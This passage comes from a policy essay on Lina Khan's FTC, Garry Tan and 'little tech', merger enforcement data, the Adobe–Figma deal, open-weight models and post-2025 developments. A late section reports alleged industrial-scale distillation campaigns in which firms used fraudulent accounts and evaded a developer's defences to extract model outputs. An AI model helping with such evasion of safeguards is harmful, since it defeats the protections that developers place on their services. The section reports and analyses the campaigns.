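| 2023 | 1,805 | 10.2% | 37 | 28 |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 9.1% | 59 | 32 |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 9.7% | 41 | 18 |

The 2023 figures come from the FTC and Justice Department's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023*, and the 2024 figures from A&O Shearman's *HSR in transition*. Those for 2025 come from a Justice Department announcement (2026) and *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart, 2026). Second requests went to 2.1% of eligible deals in 2023 and 3.0% in 2024, so Khan's 98% was about right. Some of her defenders understated the scrutiny. Drop Site News wrote that the FTC scrutinised roughly 1% of mergers, but the two agencies together investigated about a tenth of them.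 The Justice Department also took 12 of the 28 actions in 2023 and 14 of the 32 in 2024, and replacing Khan would not have changed those.

These averages don't show what happened to the deals that mattered most to the critics. In 2024 the agencies issued second requests for 47.1% of deals above $10 billion. They had also challenged more acquisitions of startups, with 14 challenges from 2020 to 2023 compared with three from 2012 to 2019, according to Broughman and colleagues. No official figure covers the deals that lawyers talked companies out of, or those too small to report, which in 2023 meant most deals under $111.4 million.

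The timing nevertheless suggests that interest rates did more than Khan to reduce exits. She took office in June 2021. Companies reported 3,152 mergers in her first full fiscal year, more than in any year from 2014 to 2020, and the number didn't fall until the next year, when it dropped to 1,805. In between, the Federal Reserve had raised its main rate from almost zero to more than 5%. Higher rates make it more expensive to borrow for an acquisition, and they lower what a buyer will pay today for profits many years away. Stock market listings also nearly stopped, though they don't need approval from an antitrust agency. Broughman and colleagues point out that a company gains less from listing if it can't use its new shares to buy others, but that probably explains only a small part of the collapse. Deals also didn't surge when the Trump administration brought fewer challenges and settled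 more of them, although the 2025 figures include Biden's last months in office.

Whether merger enforcement reduces funding for new startups is harder to establish, and the research is mixed. Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025), in *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions*, compared startups that were acquired between 2014 and 2016 with similar ones that stayed independent. Venture investment rose in the business areas of the acquired startups, as the exits argument predicts. *Killers on the Road of Emerging Start-ups* reports the opposite for purchases by the technology giants, which led to fewer new companies and less venture funding in 742 product markets between 2003 and 2021. Economists call this pattern a "kill zone". Both results could be true, because a purchase by an ordinary buyer signals that a field is worth entering, while one by a giant may signal that newcomers will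 have to compete with it. If so, an agency could do some good by challenging the giants' purchases and leaving other buyers alone.

A third study is more favourable to Khan, though it bears less on mergers. The Justice Department closed four of its seven antitrust field offices in 2013 to save money. Zhang (2023), in *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments*, followed 10,444 startups and compared those whose nearest office was farther away after the closures with the rest. Venture investment in the affected startups fell by 17%, and their chance of a successful exit in a given year fell by 2.1 percentage points. The damage was worst in industries dominated by a few companies. But the offices mainly policed cartels and bullying by incumbents, and handled mergers only when they had staff to spare. The result supports Tan's complaint about gatekeepers but isn't evidence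 against the complaint about exits. On the other side, Broughman and colleagues cite research on China, where venture investment and the number of new startups fell substantially after the government cracked down on its platform companies.

Many startups neither went public nor sold themselves. Some let employees sell shares privately, and some venture firms moved their stakes into new funds that could wait longer. Amazon copied Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection by hiring Adept's leaders and paying the company for licences, and Google did the same with Character.AI. Broughman and colleagues argue that such deals can harm competition as much as an acquisition, and that the agencies should fine companies that use them to avoid reporting. They think merger enforcement has real drawbacks, but that its benefits may outweigh them. They worry less about startup funding than some other scholars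 do, because it had declined but was still high by historical standards.

### Adobe and Figma

In September 2022 Adobe agreed to pay $20 billion for Figma, a startup whose design software runs in a web browser. The companies gave up in December 2023, saying they saw no clear path to approval from the European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. Adobe paid Figma a $1 billion break-up fee. In the United States the Justice Department, not the FTC, reviewed the deal, and no American agency had sued when it ended. Mathews, however, counted it among the deals that Khan had challenged, and other press accounts also credited the FTC.

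Figma listed on the New York Stock Exchange on 31 July 2025 at $33 a share, which valued it at about $19 billion. The shares closed that day at $115.50, valuing the company at more than $50 billion. Khan, by then out of office, wrote on X that the listing was a reminder of how much value startups can create when they grow independently instead of selling to a giant.

Khan was entitled to cite Figma as a success for the policy, though not for the FTC. But Figma is weaker evidence than its first-day share price suggests. At the offer price, investors had waited almost three years for roughly what Adobe would have paid them, plus the fee, and by early September the shares had lost more than half of their first closing price. Figma was also strong enough to wait, unlike iRobot, the maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners. Amazon dropped its bid for iRobot in January 2024 after objections from the European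 Commission and an FTC investigation, and iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. iRobot was a listed company rather than a startup, but its shareholders would surely have preferred the sale to Amazon.

### Two programmes for little tech

On 5 July 2024, three weeks before Khan's speech, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz published *The Little Tech Agenda*, a manifesto for startups that used the same "Little Tech" label as Tan. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) agreed with Tan that incumbents try to "strangle startup competition in the cradle". Tan pointed to how gatekeepers behaved on their own platforms, whereas Andreessen and Horowitz blamed regulatory capture, in which large companies shape laws and agencies to keep newcomers out. They called bad government policy the biggest threat to startups.

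Tan differed most from Andreessen and Horowitz on acquisitions. They accused regulators of "punitively blocking" the sale of startups to big companies, while there is no record of Tan criticising the FTC for blocking one. David Karpf, a professor of media at George Washington University, told Gazetteer SF that many advocates of little tech borrow the language of antitrust to argue for deregulation and bigger profits for venture capitalists, citing the complaint about blocked acquisitions as his example. Stephen DeBerry, an investor who backed Harris, objected to the term "little tech" because a firm that manages billions is not little, according to ABC News' *Which candidate is better for tech innovation*. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, which the FTC was suing over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

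The two programmes were closer on AI. The manifesto does not mention open models, but Andreessen had written in 2023 that open-source AI should be free to spread, and his firm, a16z, had led a large investment in Mistral, a French developer of open-weights models. Both firms fought SB 1047. Tan, however, supported parts of Biden's executive order on AI, while Andreessen and Horowitz listed AI among the industries that they said regulators were about to hobble with investigations and threats. Their firm's later AI policy chief argued more moderately, telling Lawfare that compliance costs burden a small company far more than Meta, where he used to work. The firm did not reject antitrust altogether. Its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) asked for clear legal protection for collaborations between companies, on terms that would depend on their market power.

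Views of Khan crossed party lines. Hoffman, Diller, Khosla and Cuban supported Harris, but so did Tan and the members of Congress who defended Khan most loudly. Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump, whose running mate admired Khan. That July, the FTC's Republican commissioners joined her in a unanimous vote to block a merger of mattress companies. An investor's holdings were a somewhat better guide to his view of her than his party was, though Cuban is an exception.

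| | Acquisitions | Platform conduct | Open models | AI safety law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | Challenge those that may lessen competition, including purchases of startups | Sue gatekeepers and set bright-line rules | In favour, with cautions | No position on SB 1047; existing law covers AI |
| Tan | Wants more possible buyers; view on blocking deals unknown | Require interoperability and curb self-preferencing | In favour | Against SB 1047; for parts of Biden's order |
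| Hoffman | Said Khan's approach hurt investment in startups | Against dismantling large companies | Unknown | Unknown |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Let big companies buy startups | Unknown | In favour | Against SB 1047 |

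## Y Combinator, Khan and open models after Khan left the FTC, 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump made Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, chair of the FTC on 20 January 2025, and Khan left the agency soon afterwards. Tan continued to call for most of what he had sought while she was chair. On 1 April he urged the Senate to support tougher antitrust enforcement, and the next day Khan and Ferguson both spoke at a Y Combinator conference in Washington.

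### Tan before the Senate

Tan (2025), in *Testimony of Garry Tan*, told the Senate antitrust subcommittee's hearing "Big Fixes for Big Tech" about three products that he thought gatekeepers had held back. One Y Combinator startup had built software to detect deepfake phone calls, in which a fraudster uses AI to imitate a voice, often to cheat someone's elderly parents. Tan (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, told Senator Cory Booker that the startup gave up and turned to selling to businesses because Apple doesn't let other companies' apps hear live calls on an iPhone. Apple has a good reason for this, because an app that can listen for fraud can also spy. But since October 2024 iPhones themselves have been able to record calls after a spoken warning to both parties, so Apple could probably find a safe way to give other apps access too.

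Tan's second product was Beeper, the messaging startup that Apple had shut out of iMessage. He imagined a similar app with a language model that would warn people about scams. He also returned to Siri, his bad example from 2024, and said Apple's monopoly had stifled its ability to use generative AI. This was his weakest case, because Apple had connected Siri to ChatGPT four months earlier, and a company that is slow to improve its own product isn't favouring it over anyone else's. In January 2026 Apple chose Google's Gemini models for a new Siri, so the improvement came from a deal between two gatekeepers.

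He wanted the law to require dominant companies to open their APIs, make their products work with other companies' products and stop favouring their own. He also asked Congress to give antitrust agencies "more powerful and targeted tools". He traced the problem to the FTC's decision in 2012 not to sue Google over self-preferencing, which he said signalled "open season" to every gatekeeper. Luther Lowe had spent years at Yelp making that complaint.

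Booker asked what breaking up the largest companies would do for startups like the deepfake detector. Tan answered that Apple might not have to sell anything and could simply lift the block. Warren, by contrast, wanted break-ups, and Khan had suggested at RemedyFest that lawmakers consider structural separations. An order to open an API is quicker and less drastic than a break-up, but someone then has to check for years that outsiders' access works as well as Apple's own, and Khan had wanted remedies that were easy to administer. Tan did not mention mergers or open-weights models in his testimony or written answers, so they don't show what he thought of the FTC's blocking of acquisitions.

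Amy Klobuchar, who had sponsored the self-preferencing bill that Tan backed in 2024, asked him about a letter that Y Combinator had sent the White House in March in support of Europe's Digital Markets Act. Under this 2022 law, the European Union designates the largest platforms as gatekeepers, sets rules for them in advance and can fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Trump had threatened tariffs over such laws in February. Tan replied that the administration should see the act as "aligning directly with American values of free enterprise and competition", and that trade policy should leave room for similar rules at home. He was taking the European Union's side in a trade dispute with his own government, which suggests that he meant it. The act would not have rescued Beeper, because the European Commission decided in February 2024 that iMessage did not qualify for the gatekeeper rules.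 European consumers have also had to wait longer for some Apple features, a delay that Apple blames on the act.

### The Little Tech Competition Summit

Y Combinator's conference on 2 April had an even more unusual mix of speakers than RemedyFest. According to Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington*, they included Khan, Ferguson, Booker, the Republican senator Josh Hawley, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Teresa Ribera of the European Commission. Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners two weeks earlier, but Bannon praised Khan for her work on large technology companies and consumer fraud.

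The speakers agreed that startups had a hard time competing, and that AT&T, IBM and Microsoft had crushed smaller rivals when the government did not intervene. They agreed less about what should come next. Hawley and Booker both wanted technology to make American workers more prosperous, a goal that Andreessen Horowitz's *Little Tech Agenda* had left out.

David Karpf, the professor who thought little tech's advocates were borrowing the language of antitrust, accepted that Tan "earnestly" believed in funding startups and staying out of their way. But he thought the aim was a pathway "to make their investors billions", and that the movement was defending Big Tech's right to take over small companies. The claim about takeovers fits Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about blocked acquisitions better than it fits Tan, who had just spent a Senate hearing discussing how Apple and Google treat other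 companies' products.

Gary Shapiro, who ran the Consumer Technology Association, the industry's largest trade group, had denied in January any schism between large and small technology companies. "They agree on everything," he said, except in some extremely narrow areas. Charles Hudson, the founder of the venture firm Precursor Ventures, disagreed. He told Gazetteer SF that people used to assume a company like Google would still care about small companies' problems after it became big. Now a few companies control how technology products reach the public, and their development teams are so large that they have less need to buy startups. Startups can't afford much lobbying, so wealthy investors do it for them.

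Hudson's account explains Tan's testimony better than Shapiro's. Apple's control over the iPhone benefits Apple at the expense of a startup that needs live call audio. Shapiro has a better case on AI, where Y Combinator, Microsoft and Meta all signed the same open letter in July 2026.

### The noncompete ban, the Meta suit and the cloud inquiry

The ban on noncompete clauses, which Tan had singled out for praise in 2024, never took effect. A judge in Pennsylvania refused to block it and one in Florida blocked it for a single company, but in August 2024 a Texas court set it aside for everyone, according to the FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026). The Texas court held that the FTC had exceeded its powers and that the rule was arbitrary and capricious. The FTC appealed under Khan, but under Ferguson it voted 3–1 on 5 September 2025 to drop the appeals.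 It removed the rule from the federal code in February 2026.

In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson and his fellow Republican Melissa Holyoak called the noncompete rule's illegality "patently obvious". They objected that the rule would have voided 30 million private contracts and displaced laws in 46 states. They agreed with Khan that noncompete clauses "can be pernicious", but preferred to sue over the worst ones. A day earlier, the FTC had stopped a pet cremation company, Gateway Pet Memorial Services, from enforcing most of its noncompete clauses. Ferguson and Holyoak pointed out that the agency had brought only four such cases under Biden. Their criticism is fair, but each case frees only one company's workers, while the rule would have covered almost every noncompete clause in the country.

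Ferguson kept the suit against Meta going, and the trial began in April 2025. On 18 November Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). To show that Meta had an illegal monopoly, the FTC first had to define the market that Meta monopolised. It chose "personal social networking", which included Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Boasberg found that this was no longer a separate market. He noted that Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest watching short videos from strangers, which TikTok and YouTube also offer. Once he counted those two as competitors, Meta's share was too small for a monopoly, so he did not have to decide whether Meta had harmed competition by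 buying Instagram and WhatsApp.

The FTC announced its appeal on 20 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). Its main argument was that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued in 2020, rather than when the case came to trial (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that Meta replied in August that the agency could not prove a monopoly, and that the FTC was still pressing the appeal in October.

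If a monopoly has to last until the trial, any company can win by delaying until its market changes, and technology markets change quickly. But a break-up order is supposed to cure a present problem, and splitting a company that had already lost its dominance would do little good. The case also suggests that big lawsuits, Khan's preferred approach, are slow. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, and the purchase was still in the courts 14 years later.

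FTC staff published a report on Khan's inquiry into AI partnerships on 17 January 2025, three days before she lost the chair. It covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, which involved more than $20 billion of investment, according to the FTC. Khan had asked at RemedyFest whether the cloud companies demanded something in return. The staff found that the companies had gained shares of revenue and ownership, and some consultation, control and exclusivity rights. They worried that these terms could make it harder for others to get computing power and engineers.

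The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) states on its cover that it makes no finding about whether anyone broke the law. Such a report can help a later chair decide what to investigate, but it doesn't oblige anyone to change a contract. Seven months later, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still described the report's significance under Trump as uncertain.

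### DeepSeek, and who publishes the weights now

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at a much lower cost. Khan responded in February in a New York Times article, "Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants". She saw DeepSeek as a warning that companies like Google and Amazon had become vulnerable because they had kept their dominance by buying rivals and building barriers to competition. She cited Boeing as a precedent, since the government had treated it as a national champion and allowed it to absorb its last American rival in 1997. She also recalled that Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but left it largely unused until its researchers moved to newer companies. She wrote that developers should release enough about their models for startups to avoid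 depending on dominant firms' prices.

In *Earth to Lina Khan*, M.G. Siegler, a technology writer who had invested for Google's venture arm, quoted the article almost in full and disputed nearly every paragraph. He argued that the AI market was, if anything, too competitive. He saw researchers leaving Google to build what it had neglected as an example of "the market working". He thought American limits on chip exports had forced DeepSeek to be efficient, and that nothing stopped an American company from doing the same. He also noted that Microsoft and OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's closed models. If they were right, R1, Khan's example of openness, had benefited from a closed developer's spending.

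Siegler was right that Khan hadn't connected her evidence to her conclusion. Google's and Amazon's old acquisitions do little to explain why a Chinese company found a cheaper way to train a model, and in early 2025 at least five American developers were spending heavily to outdo one another. He partly conceded her point on openness, saying her idea might even be good. Later events supported this part of her argument best, though no one in Washington would have welcomed them.

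The open models that American startups now use are largely Chinese. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture firm Sequoia Capital, cites an estimate that Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis of 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. This measures what developers modify, which isn't the same as what customers use. Sequoia also thinks that most American AI startups use Chinese weights somewhere in their products. Tunguz (2026), in *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier*, lists the four open models that drew level with closed ones on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. None took a real lead, and all four are Chinese: DeepSeek's R1, two GLM models from Z.AI, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

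Khan's hope has therefore come partly true. A founder in 2026 can download a model not far behind the best closed ones and move it between hosts, as she had wanted. NTIA's doubts seemed reasonable in 2024 but now look weaker, because several companies with restricted access to American chips have built models close to the best. But nobody has used open weights to overtake the leading closed developers.

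Meta, the main American supplier of open models when Khan spoke in July 2024, has become less open. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, and in April 2026 Meta launched its Muse Spark model without publishing the weights. Khan had warned of companies that are "open-first, closed-later", and Meta's change seems to support that warning better than her Facebook precedent did. The damage to startups was small because they could switch to Qwen or DeepSeek. It would have been much larger if Meta had been the only supplier, as Paul Buchheit had feared.

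American developers have been slow to fill the gap. In July 2026, Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) said it was "still early days" for open models in the United States. Thinking Machines, the company of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, had just released its first open-weight model, and Reflection AI, valued at $25 billion, had yet to release one. The reason, according to Axios, is that the owner of a closed model can charge for every query, while the publisher of an open one has to earn money some other way. This complicates Khan's case and Tan's, because the low price that helps startups also discourages companies from supplying the models. Chinese companies have the same problem, and they could also stop publishing their best weights.

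On 24 July 2026 Y Combinator signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with 24 other organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. The signatories made much the same case for open models as Khan had two years earlier. They admitted that nobody can recall weights after publishing them or easily trace modified copies, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail or leak. They did not discuss biological weapons. Their argument is reasonable for software flaws, which a defender can repair, but less convincing for biological weapons, because a defence may take years to develop.

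The letter had 235 signatories by early August, including Amazon and OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). He credits Microsoft with organising it and thinks it was meant to head off government limits on open models. The companies that Khan called gatekeepers signed in support of open weights, presumably without expecting to lose much from them, since startups still rent these companies' computers to run the models.

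### The dispute over distillation

The letter's signatories also defended distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to one model and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. Many companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is over developers who distil a competitor's closed model without permission, which the competitor's terms of service usually forbid.

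Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in February 2026 of "industrial-scale distillation attacks" on its models. According to Just Security, the campaigns used fraudulent accounts and deliberately evaded Anthropic's defences. The White House later made a similar accusation against entities based mainly in China, which the Chinese embassy called "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. On 8 September the NSA published an advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA that accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the six companies had allegedly extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models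 since late 2024.

In 2025 a leading model's output often cost about $15 per million tokens, so ten billion tokens would cost about $150,000, a tiny fraction of what it costs to develop such a model. The closed developers are angry because they have less reason to spend that money if a competitor can copy much of the result for $150,000. The American government worries that the copied abilities will reach China's armed forces. But outsiders can't easily measure how much a model gains from distillation, as Just Security concedes, and DeepSeek and the others clearly did a lot of original engineering too.

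Tan told CNBC in September 2026 that he opposed action against distillation and favoured a balance of open and closed models. The call for balance is milder than his advice of June 2024, when he told officials to put open models first. His position on distillation seems to go further than the letter his firm had signed. The signatories accepted that unlawful extraction from closed models was a legitimate concern and wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with it.

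Y Combinator has an interest in the matter because many startups depend on open models made by Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, which are all on the agencies' list. If the government punished distillation by keeping those models out of the United States, Tan's companies would lose their cheapest source of models. American developers also learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital describes Western laboratories that use them as teacher models, and gives Thinking Machines' first model as an example.

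Competition is another argument against restricting distillation. Khan had warned in 2024 about licences that stop developers from using a model to compete with its owner, and a ban on training with a model's outputs has that effect. A startup that pays for a closed model's answers but may not train on them is in a weak position if the price rises. Even so, the agencies have the stronger argument about fake accounts. A government can prosecute fraud without restricting distillation in general, and the agencies accept that the technique is legitimate, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. It is harder to decide what to do about a useful model that someone has already trained that way and published.

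### Tan's and Khan's politics since

Outside antitrust, Tan and Khan have moved further apart. In November 2025 Khan became a co-chair of the transition team of Zohran Mamdani, New York's newly elected mayor, a democratic socialist who wanted higher taxes on the rich. Tan opposes local wealth taxes. In February 2026 he launched Garry's List, a political non-profit and blog. Its political action committee helped fight San Francisco's "Overpaid CEO" tax, which voters rejected in June, according to Gazetteer SF. That month Tan interviewed Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, before a paying audience at Y Combinator's building. The reporter had expected an argument, but Tan mostly nodded along.
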